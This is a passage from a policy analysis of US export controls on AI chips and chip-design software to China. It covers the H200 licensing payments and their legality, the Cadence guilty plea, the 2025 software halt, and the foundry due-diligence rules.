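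Few of these chips reached China in the first half of the year. On the day BIS posted the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted a remark by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200. On 14 July Kessler told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers.

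Beijing was holding the trade back with import permits of its own, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, one permit at a time. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips and reported that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. (Tencent's 150,000 in the committee's data is higher, possibly because that count includes AMD's chips.)

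Hong Kong was one of the few places where buyers could put the chips under both governments' rules. China wanted most of them outside the mainland, while the US rule favoured only chips for users in China or Macau, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

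Even so, sales picked up. By late August Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), but it still forecast no revenue from data-centre processors there. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia announced on 17 November.

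At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. That is roughly consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each, but far below the 600,000 said to be in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on the same day that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The stock in Hong Kong would be enough to explain it, but politics may have contributed, since Washington was scrutinising Nvidia's business in China more closely after Huang's resignation that month. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to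 Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Does a payment turn the control into a tax?

Critics of the payments argue that a 25% charge serves no security purpose if the H200 is safe to sell to Tencent, and doesn't make the sale safe if it isn't. They also worry that the payments reward the government for granting licences, a precedent that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned against in 2025.

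Defenders answer that officials first decide, on security grounds, which chip is old enough to sell, and that the payment then gives the public a share of a profit that exists only because the government allowed the sale. ArentFox Schiff quotes Trump as saying that the H200 policy would "benefit American taxpayers". A charge may also discourage some purchases by making American chips more expensive for Chinese buyers, although that works against the aim of keeping those buyers on American technology.

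The H20 is a difficult case for defenders of the licensing policy. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the chip, citing the risk that China would use it in a supercomputer. By August it was ready to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Officials explained the change by the chip's age and by trade talks with China, but neither explanation addresses the supercomputer risk.

Whether or not the policy is wise, it faces legal objections. The 2018 Act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could reply that Nvidia pays on its sales, not its application, but that distinction is weak if the licence depends on a promise to pay.

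The Constitution also says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value rather than the services the exporter used. A 15% share of revenue has the same defect. The best defence is that the companies agreed to pay, though critics would say the agreement was hardly voluntary because the government controls the licences.

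The 25% payment on the H200 is easier to defend legally because the government collects it as a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the rule requires them to be sent to the United States for testing, so the government can charge duty when they arrive. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff increase came alongside the export rule and used the same performance thresholds. The Constitution allows import duties, and a defender of the payment could add that chips merely passing through the United States aren't exports "from any State" in the ordinary sense.

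A court might still judge the tariff by its effect rather than its name. These chips enter the United States only because the export rule requires it, and importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they re-export. The tariff therefore raises money from sales to China only if the government withholds that refund. The 15% arrangement looks hard to defend, but the tariff could well survive. Neither may ever be seriously tested in court, because the exporter has the clearest right to sue and wants the licence.

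### Bills to limit the licences

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would treat sales of advanced chips much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before it licensed a sale to China or another adversary, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

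The blocking power is limited because the President can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. Notification might matter more, because lawmakers would have learned of the 879,000 chips before approval instead of months later.

The SAFE CHIPS Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences to China for 30 months for any chip better than those already allowed when the senators wrote the bill. That would have excluded the H200.

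The GAIN AI Act would give American customers the first chance to buy AI chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law. BIS then included a similar idea in the January rule's conditions on US orders and foundry capacity. BIS can drop those conditions at any time, without the act of Congress that repealing a statute would require.

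In mid-November 2026 Congress was still "moving to tighten chip curbs", in Stanciuc's words, and none of the three bills appears to have become law since. Any that have not passed both chambers will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

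## Chip-design software and the 2025 halt in sales to China

In May 2025, BIS sent letters halting sales of chip-design software to all of China, six weeks after it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 the same way. It withdrew the software letters 40 days later. How much such a halt can achieve depends on what the software does and how easily a Chinese designer could manage with old copies, stolen copies or a Chinese substitute.

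### From circuit description to foundry files

Engineers begin a chip by describing it in a hardware language such as Verilog, which looks like program code. The description sets out what the circuit must do on each tick of its clock. A simulator then runs it on ordinary computers with test inputs to find mistakes. In Cornell's *ECE 5745 Tutorial 5*, students do this with a Synopsys program called VCS, and they use it again on later versions of the design. Simulating a whole large chip is extremely slow, so big designers also buy or borrow emulators, cabinets of special hardware that imitate the chip much faster.

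The next program turns the description into a network of logic gates, the small circuits that do the chip's basic operations. Layout software positions the gates and draws the wires between them in a dozen or more layers. The wires and transistors have unwanted electrical effects on each other, called parasitics, which slow the signals. An extraction program estimates these effects from the layout, and timing software uses the estimates to look for paths where a signal would arrive late.

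Finally, a verification program checks the layout against the foundry's rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires, and against the circuit the engineers meant to build. The designer then sends the foundry a set of files describing the shapes in every layer. Correcting a mistake after this point can cost tens of millions of dollars on a leading-edge chip and delay the chip by months.

### Why the tools must fit the factory

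Every step after the first simulations depends on where the chip will be made. The foundry gives its customers a process design kit, which contains layout rules and models of how its transistors behave, and tests particular tools with that kit. When the foundry changes its process, the toolmakers have to change their programs too. For example, Cadence extended its layout and extraction programs to support a new Samsung process, according to eeNews Europe's *Cadence has tools for Samsung gate all around process*.

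Siemens' *Mastering parasitic extraction at the 3 nm process node* (2024) explains why extraction has become harder. Slight differences in the geometry around a transistor now change several electrical effects at once. Older programs compare the layout with a stored set of patterns and can't capture all the variations. A poor model of the transistor makes the timing estimates wrong, so the finished chip may not run at the planned speed.

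A new toolmaker has to persuade a leading foundry to share confidential details of a process that is still in development, then persuade designers to risk an expensive chip on its software. Foundries work this closely with only a few toolmakers, and designers prefer tools that the foundry has already tested. Each generation of chips also needs more automation than the last, because chip complexity grows roughly 50% a year while designers' productivity grows only about 20%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*.

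This is why three companies dominate. TrendForce estimated that in 2024 Synopsys had 31% of the world market, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA 13%. Together they had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to an April 2025 Xinhua figure cited in a Reuters report that Free Malaysia Today published as *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025).

China is a large market for Cadence and Synopsys, though not their main one. About 12% of Cadence's 2024 revenue came from China ($573 million of $4.64 billion), according to the research firm Kharon. For Synopsys, the share was about 16%, or nearly $1 billion, in its financial year to October 2024.

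### The control on gate-all-around design since 2022

A transistor is a switch with a gate that turns current on and off. In older chips, the gate lies flat on top of the channel that carries the current. In most leading chips of the past decade, the channel is a raised fin and the gate covers three sides of it. In the newest design, called gate-all-around, the gate surrounds the channel completely, so very small transistors control the current better and waste less power.

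In August 2022 BIS announced a control on software for designing gate-all-around chips (*Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls*, 2022). It called the technology key to chips of the 3-nanometre generation and below, and listed defence and communications satellites among its uses. The control was multilateral, since the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on it in December 2021. BIS delayed the software part by 60 days, to 14 October 2022, so that companies could comment first (Kelley Drye, *U.S. Implements New Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*).

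Export-control entry 3D006 covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with any gate-all-around structure, if the software turns a circuit description into layout files or optimises power or timing. Sellers need a licence to send it to many countries, including China. The meaning of "specially designed" is open to some dispute, because toolmakers often add gate-all-around features to an existing product, as Cadence did for Samsung. In practice, a toolmaker can withhold those features from Chinese customers and keep selling them the rest of the product.

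The 2022 control leaves a great deal of chip design outside its scope. TSMC used fin transistors through its 3-nanometre generation and began volume production of gate-all-around chips only in late 2025. All six Nvidia chips whose performance figures appear earlier have fin transistors, and so do the best chips that SMIC makes in China. In May 2025, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched its own 3-nanometre processor, made by TSMC. The 2022 control did not block it because that process also uses fins.

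BIS puts most other design software under the code 3D991 and the related technology under 3E991. It controls both only for anti-terrorism reasons, so sales to ordinary Chinese customers need no licence. But the December 2024 rule that brought high-bandwidth memory under control requires a licence if the seller knows that the customer will use the software to design advanced chips, including chips with fin-shaped transistors, for production in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement doesn't cover Chinese companies that design chips for production in Taiwan or South Korea.

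### Cadence and the military university

Ordinary design tools also need a licence when the buyer is on the Entity List. Cadence broke that rule for more than five years, and in July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls.

The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put it on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American processors in its Tianhe supercomputers. US officials believe that these machines support simulations of nuclear explosions. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary then made at least 56 unlawful exports to the university by September 2020, worth about $45.3 million, under the customer name Central South CAD Center. (The department's web page on the case says 59.)

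Cadence admitted that some of its staff in China knew who the customer was. On the day of the listing, its export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need export licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". In January 2016, a salesperson wrote to a professor at the university that future projects could continue under the CSCC name or any other, and the professor chose CSCC. Cadence staff also emailed licence keys to university addresses and installed hardware on the campus.

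People outside the Chinese sales team saw other warning signs. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* quotes a credit manager remarking of the customer in April 2020 that "there is literally nothing about them in English" and adding that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence's subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of tools to the customer. The customer's street address in Cadence's database did not exist, but it differed by one syllable from an address on the campus. A technician who went there described a "military based campus".

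In Cadence's defence, employees in China hid the connection from its compliance staff, and until 2019 a single officer handled export compliance for the whole company. Cadence's American lawyers found the warning signs in 2020, during a review of Chinese customers, and ended the sales. But the company then agreed to move the contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that supplied processors for the same supercomputers. It transferred software and designs to Phytium until February 2021, although one employee wrote that Phytium and CSCC were "the same customer". By then some senior executives in the United States had read a message in which the head of CSCC said much the same, so it is hard to blame only the sales office in China.

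The criminal penalty was $117.8 million, made up of a $72.5 million fine and forfeiture of the $45.3 million. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total was about $140.6 million, roughly three times the value of the goods and 3% of Cadence's 2024 revenue. Cadence also accepted three years of probation and two export compliance audits. A judge had to approve the plea, and the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), last updated that September, records no sentence.

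Nearly $32 million of the $45.3 million was for hardware that Cadence sold or lent, along with some related software. The hardware came with technicians to install and repair it. Ready-made circuit designs accounted for $10.8 million, and other software for only $2.6 million.

### The halt of May to July 2025

On 28 May 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had told American suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. BIS had already notified Cadence on 23 May, according to the company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*. Cadence now needed a licence for all software under 3D991 and technology under 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) confirmed that Siemens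 received its notice the same day and restricted its customers' access.

BIS cited an unacceptable risk that the tools would be used for or diverted to military purposes. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called this a novel use of the "is informed" letter. BIS had usually named particular buyers in such letters, but here it treated all of China as the risk. The letters formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban, but this made little difference to a company that had no licences and handled thousands of downloads and support calls a day.

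Synopsys was slower to react, apparently because it heard later. When the news broke, it said it had received no notice of new restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip design software giant pauses China sales and suspends financial guidance*. That may well have been true, since BIS seems to have written to the three companies on different days. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, a day after presenting its quarterly results, and suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the year (Synopsys, 2025).

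On 30 May Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal letter that Reuters saw. The company interpreted the restrictions as covering every customer in China, including employees of multinational companies working there. It also blocked Chinese customers from its online support portal. Cadence said it was still asking BIS what the requirements meant and left its forecast unchanged, according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025).

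In response to the news, Cadence's shares fell by almost 11% on 28 May and Synopsys's by almost 10%. Synopsys fell another 1.6% the next day, for a two-day loss of more than 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025).

BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, with immediate effect. Synopsys (2025) announced that it was restoring access, as did Cadence in a filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. Synopsys's announcement gave no reason for the change, but the timing leaves little doubt that it was part of a trade deal over rare earths. In April, China had begun to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but the United States soon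 complained that the magnets were still not arriving, and then restricted exports of design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. After further talks in London in June, China agreed to approve rare-earth exports and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions.

In June, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis had linked the letters to the dispute over rare earths and written that the administration might withdraw them if relations improved.

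The letters are hard to defend on BIS's stated grounds. Between May and July neither the software nor the customers changed, so either the military risk had been smaller than BIS claimed or the administration accepted it in exchange for magnets. The exchange may have been sensible, because American arms manufacturers need magnets too. But if BIS presents a bargaining move as a finding about military risk, companies and allied governments have less reason to believe its later findings.

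The halt also hurt Synopsys beyond the 34 days of lost sales. In September 2025 its shares fell by about 36% in one day after weak results from its business in ready-made circuit designs. The company blamed export restrictions that had disrupted new projects in China, along with problems at a large foundry customer and some of its own decisions. A Chinese company planning a chip over two or three years has to consider whether its supplier will still be available at the end, and lifting the restrictions did not remove that uncertainty.

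### Can BIS control software as it controls chips?

A chip in China keeps working without its maker's help, but lawfully obtained design software usually stops working when its licence expires. Toolmakers mostly sell time-limited licences, commonly for about three years, and the program runs only with a valid key. Kirkland & Ellis point out that the letters did not affect copies already installed in China but barred updates, patches and other services. A 40-day halt would therefore have disabled only the few copies whose keys expired during that time, while a three-year halt would have disabled most of them.

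There is some evidence that keys work as a control. Between 2016 and 2021, gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron each download its software after BIS had put them on the Entity List. They could not unlock most of what they downloaded because Cadence had stopped issuing them keys, but BIS still counted the downloads as violations. The sales to the military university show that this protection depends heavily on the seller. A key is a short file, and Cadence's own employees emailed it to the customer. BIS's December 2024 rule made explicit that a key needs the same licence as the software it unlocks.

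The effect of losing software updates depends on which foundry makes a customer's chips. A company that designs for TSMC's newest process needs new versions of its tools every time TSMC revises the design kit. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its processes change more slowly, so old versions of the tools should stay useful for longer. Cutting off updates therefore most harms Chinese designers that depend on foreign foundries, and those foundries must already check whom they make advanced chips for.

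Piracy weakens the control further. Cracked copies, which run without a valid key, have circulated for decades, though nobody outside the companies concerned knows how many Chinese firms use them. A cracked copy does the same calculations as a paid one, but its user gets no support or updates and risks a lawsuit, because some programs report unlicensed use to their maker. That risk matters much more to a company with customers and assets abroad than to a military institute that designs for a Chinese foundry, the kind of user BIS said it was worried about.

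Unlike software, emulators cannot be copied from the internet. They are large and expensive, and somebody has to install and maintain them, so BIS can control them in much the same way as AI servers. The Cadence case suggests that emulators matter to China's supercomputer designers. In late 2020, when Cadence considered taking back the machines it had loaned, its sales director in China warned that the customer's projects could not be delayed any further.

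Another weakness of the May letters was that they applied according to where the parties were, whereas the AI chip rules also depend on who owns a company. A Chinese group could arguably have bought the tools through a subsidiary in Singapore and had engineers there use them, as long as nobody in China took part and the group was not a military end user. An American company's engineers in Shanghai, however, lost access. If BIS wanted a lasting control on design software, it would probably have to copy the ownership test from the chip rules.

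### The "true choke point" and the Chinese toolmakers

In May 2025 a former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the design-software companies were "the true choke point". The official added that the first Trump administration had considered restricting their sales but decided this would be too aggressive.

This view has considerable merit. BIS stopped sales across China within about a week by sending only a few letters. Customers also have to keep renewing their software licences, which gives the United States leverage over them that it doesn't have over the owner of a smuggled server.

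The main Chinese alternative is Empyrean, a Beijing company founded in 2009. Its tools cover the full design process for analogue circuits and display panels, but only parts of the process for large digital chips, which include AI processors. Its revenue in 2024 was about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million), up 21% from 2023 but less than a third of what Cadence alone earned in China. At that growth rate, Empyrean would need more than six years to match Cadence's Chinese sales, even if those stayed flat. BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024, which makes it harder for it to buy American technology.

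Revenue probably understates what Chinese companies could do in an emergency. Huawei, which lost normal access to American tools in 2019, said in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips of the 14-nanometre generation and older. It has continued to make more advanced processors than that, perhaps using older American software. Chinese toolmakers can also work closely with SMIC, which has a strong incentive to share its process details with them. A designer who will use SMIC anyway needs only a tool that fits SMIC's process, even if it would not work at TSMC.

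The claim seems right for the newest foreign processes but doubtful for chips made in China, where manufacturing limits Chinese companies more than design does. SMIC can't produce enough advanced chips from existing designs, so taking away the software would not reduce output for some time. Over a longer period, a complete cut-off would make designing new chips slower and more prone to error for Chinese companies, though piracy and domestic tools would partly offset this.

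Cutting off China's access to American chip-design software also tends to weaken American leverage. Shares in Empyrean and other Chinese toolmakers jumped after news of the halt, presumably because investors expected Chinese chip companies to start buying from them. Those chip companies had previously had little reason to accept inferior tools. A permanent ban would at least have done its full damage to them before substitutes were ready. The 40-day halt warned them and then restored their access to American tools while they prepared, which looks like the worst combination if the aim is to preserve that leverage.

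### New threats and a Chinese AI partner

Design software soon came up again in the trade dispute. In October 2025, after China announced wider controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He dropped the threat after he and Xi Jinping reached an agreement at the end of October.

BIS does not appear to have imposed any general control on design software since. Its summary of the November 2026 rule covers data centres, chip sales and foundries, and includes no new restriction on design tools. Morrison Foerster note that the rule's licence requirement for five more countries extends to software and technology related to the controlled chips, which is narrower than a control on chip-design tools in general. As of early December 2026, then, the main limits on selling design software to China are still the gate-all-around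 control, the requirement based on the seller's knowledge, and the restrictions on listed and military buyers.

Synopsys is planning to do more business in China. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, an AI model for chip design. Synopsys's chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, then said the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to make similar tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia report. He said designers now had to finish a chip in under a year. A Chinese partner makes commercial sense because OpenAI does not offer its models in China.

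The current rules do not clearly forbid such a partnership. Synopsys would need a licence if the partner were on the Entity List, as the Chinese AI company Zhipu has been since January 2025, or if the product included the gate-all-around features. It would also have to be careful about what it gave the partner for training, since details of how its tools work could count as controlled technology. The partnership would be an obvious target for another letter from BIS, especially if the AI version helped Chinese companies design data-centre chips much faster.

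AI could also make the toolmakers easier to replace. IT之家 reports a widespread view that AI might displace the software Synopsys built its business on. AI systems that can write and test large programs should help Empyrean fill the gaps in its product range, and they may help it more than they help Synopsys, which has fewer gaps to fill. But AI can't supply a foundry's confidential measurements. A Chinese toolmaker can get those from SMIC, but it would still need TSMC's cooperation to get them for TSMC's newest processes.

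## Chips made abroad: the foreign direct product rule and the duties of foundries

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia never enters the United States. BIS can control it only if it is "subject to the EAR". A foreign-made product can qualify in two main ways, either because of how much American content it contains or because of the technology and machines its maker used.

### American content: the de minimis test

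Under BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, a foreign-made product with American parts generally stays outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for products going to a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and Cuba. Sellers calculate this share themselves, following BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734*. They count only the American parts that would need a licence if shipped to the same country on their own, and divide the market value of those parts by the market price of the finished product.

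Suppose a Japanese company sells a measuring instrument to a factory in China for $200,000. The instrument contains $40,000 of American converter chips that would need a licence for China and $30,000 of American screens and power supplies that would not. Only the converters count, so the share is 20% of the price and the sale is outside the EAR. If the company uses $60,000 of converters instead and keeps the same price, the share rises to 30% and the instrument is subject to the EAR. The instrument may still not need a licence, but the company must check.

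This test does little to control AI chips. Technology and source code used to design or produce a product don't count as content, no matter how much of its value comes from them. An H100 designed in California, with a processor made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, may contain almost no American parts.

### American tools: the foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule covers products made with American technology, whatever they contain. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out several versions of the rule, and the version for AI chips has a product condition and a destination condition.

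To meet the product condition, the item must be a controlled AI chip, a computer containing one, or a closely related product. It must also be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant where an essential machine is the product of such technology or software. One such machine is enough, even if it is a testing machine built outside the United States.

The destination condition used to cover China, other listed countries, and companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope when it rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

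Suppose a start-up in Seoul designs an AI processor with Synopsys's software, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The chip does 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 6,400 and it falls under 3A090.a. TSMC's production line depends on etching machines from Lam Research, so the chip meets the product condition. The design software would probably be enough by itself. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR wherever TSMC sends it.

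A chip can be subject to US law without needing a licence. The start-up would need one to sell the chip to a company in Shanghai, but not to a Japanese-owned data centre in Osaka that serves Japanese customers. The chip would still be subject to US law in Osaka, so a later change of user or use could require a licence.

A stricter version of the rule applies to Huawei. BIS wrote it in 2020 and extended the approach to other Chinese organisations in 2022, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. The Huawei version has no performance threshold, so it covers even a simple chip made with the listed American tools if the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the deal. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, accounting for about 14% of TSMC's revenue, but TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020.

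### How Huawei obtained chips from TSMC

Huawei later got TSMC chips through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo ordered a processor die that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor for data centres. The Ascend 910 family's published speed of about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives a TPP of about 5,120. At that TPP, TSMC would have needed a licence to ship the chip to any company in China, even one with no connection to Huawei.

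The arrangement became public in October 2024, after the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In November, Reuters reported that BIS had ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping AI chips of the 7-nanometre generation and newer to Chinese customers. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

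The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated the number of dies at more than 2 million, and Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that many dies would be enough for at most 1 million to 1.5 million of those processors.

In April 2025, before BIS had announced any penalty, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the investigation. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of knowingly dealing with Huawei, but a weaker explanation of why TSMC made such a powerful chip for a Chinese customer without a licence.

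### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on 16 January 2025, about three months after the discovery. BIS explained in the rule why a foundry might not know what it was making. A customer can understate a chip's performance, and the contract may forbid the foundry to study the design file, which is hard to interpret anyway. The customer can also send the finished dies to another company, which combines them into one package that exceeds the limits.

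BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It now concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. The A100, which only just exceeds them, has about 54 billion transistors.

Under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. Because the presumption covers most modern phone and laptop processors, BIS provided three ways to overcome it.

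The first relies on the designer. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, whose classification a foundry may accept. Other designers count as "authorised" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of allied and partner countries, have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry passes this to BIS every quarter, along with the models and quantities it has sold. BIS meant to require these designers to apply for approval by 13 April 2026, but that month it moved the deadline to 31 December in a Federal Register notice. After that, applicants can keep authorised status for 180 days.

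The second way to overcome the presumption is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The third is for one of 24 approved packaging companies to confirm that the package is under the same limit. These companies include TSMC, Samsung, Intel, and the specialist packagers ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

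A transistor count is easier to verify than a performance claim, but it doesn't match the control thresholds exactly. A chip one-third the size of an A100 would be controlled because of its performance density, but it would have only about 18 billion transistors and so fall under the transistor limit. A foundry that knew the chip's true performance would need a licence to ship it, but one that had only the customer's false data sheet would probably ship it without a licence.

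### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

Treating a chip as 3A090.a matters only if the sale then needs a licence. BIS had created a worldwide licence requirement a day before it published the foundry rule, in the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which also placed the first controls on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law-firm summary, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions.

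The rule divided countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could mostly buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. BIS would continue to presume that licence applications for China and other arms-embargoed countries should be refused. Most other countries had a national limit of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. Data-centre companies could get more by qualifying for a special status, and buyers of fewer than about 1,700 H100s a year would generally not need a licence.

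Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had campaigned against it. The European Commission had objected because only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, although goods move freely among all 27. President Trump was also beginning a visit to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where American companies hoped to sell far more chips than the national limits would have allowed.

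These objections concerned the national limits and the burden on ordinary buyers. BIS could have addressed them and still kept a worldwide licence requirement for chips from unvetted designers, but it announced that it would not enforce the rule at all.

### Senator Warren's letter

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised this gap in a letter to Kessler on 23 July 2026. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026), she argued that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule had "created a foundry loophole". A foundry could still presume that a chip for an unknown company in Malaysia was an advanced AI chip, but could ship it anyway because shipments to Malaysia did not require a licence. She used a power in the 2018 Act to demand documents, and complained that Kessler had not confirmed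 whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

The text of the foundry rule supports her. BIS wrote in January 2025 that the worldwide licence requirement "works in conjunction with" the presumption. Few companies would give up sales to comply with a requirement that the government had publicly promised not to enforce, though a cautious foundry might have continued to follow it because it stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

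Warren overstated the loophole's effect when she wrote that it had brought back "the very circumstances" in which Huawei obtained its chips. Sophgo was based in China, and BIS never stopped requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent there, so the presumption would still have applied to another order like Sophgo's. The loophole did leave a real danger that a company in a third country could get chips by hiding its Chinese owner or customer. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had cut off PowerAIR, a company in Singapore, after a review of its customers.

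In April 2026, three months before Warren's letter, BIS extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approval, which suggests it thought the foundry rule still worked. In a separate dispute over sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, officials also denied that there had been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

The administration in effect answered Warren with the November 2026 rule. BIS wrote in it that the AI Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced", and presented that rule's removal as a formality that completed the decision of May 2025. But the new rule also strengthened the presumption and added licence requirements for five countries where a front company might operate. The administration thus conceded much of Warren's practical point, though not that it had caused the problem. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National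 Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, so the White House may no longer have been willing to leave the matter to Kessler's agency.

### Fewer ways to overcome the presumption

Under the November rule, the routes available to a chip designer depend on where it is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Korean newspaper ETNews reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) that the two routes based on transistor counts are now closed to designers from countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to those in five newly listed countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. ETNews says the aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies from dividing an AI chip into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

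| Designer | Routes under the January 2025 rule | Routes since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Based in Taiwan or an allied country, without a Chinese parent | Approved or authorised status, or transistor count | Unchanged |
| Based in Malaysia or Singapore, without a Chinese parent | Approved status or transistor count | Approved status only |
| Based in China, or with a Chinese parent | Transistor count | None |

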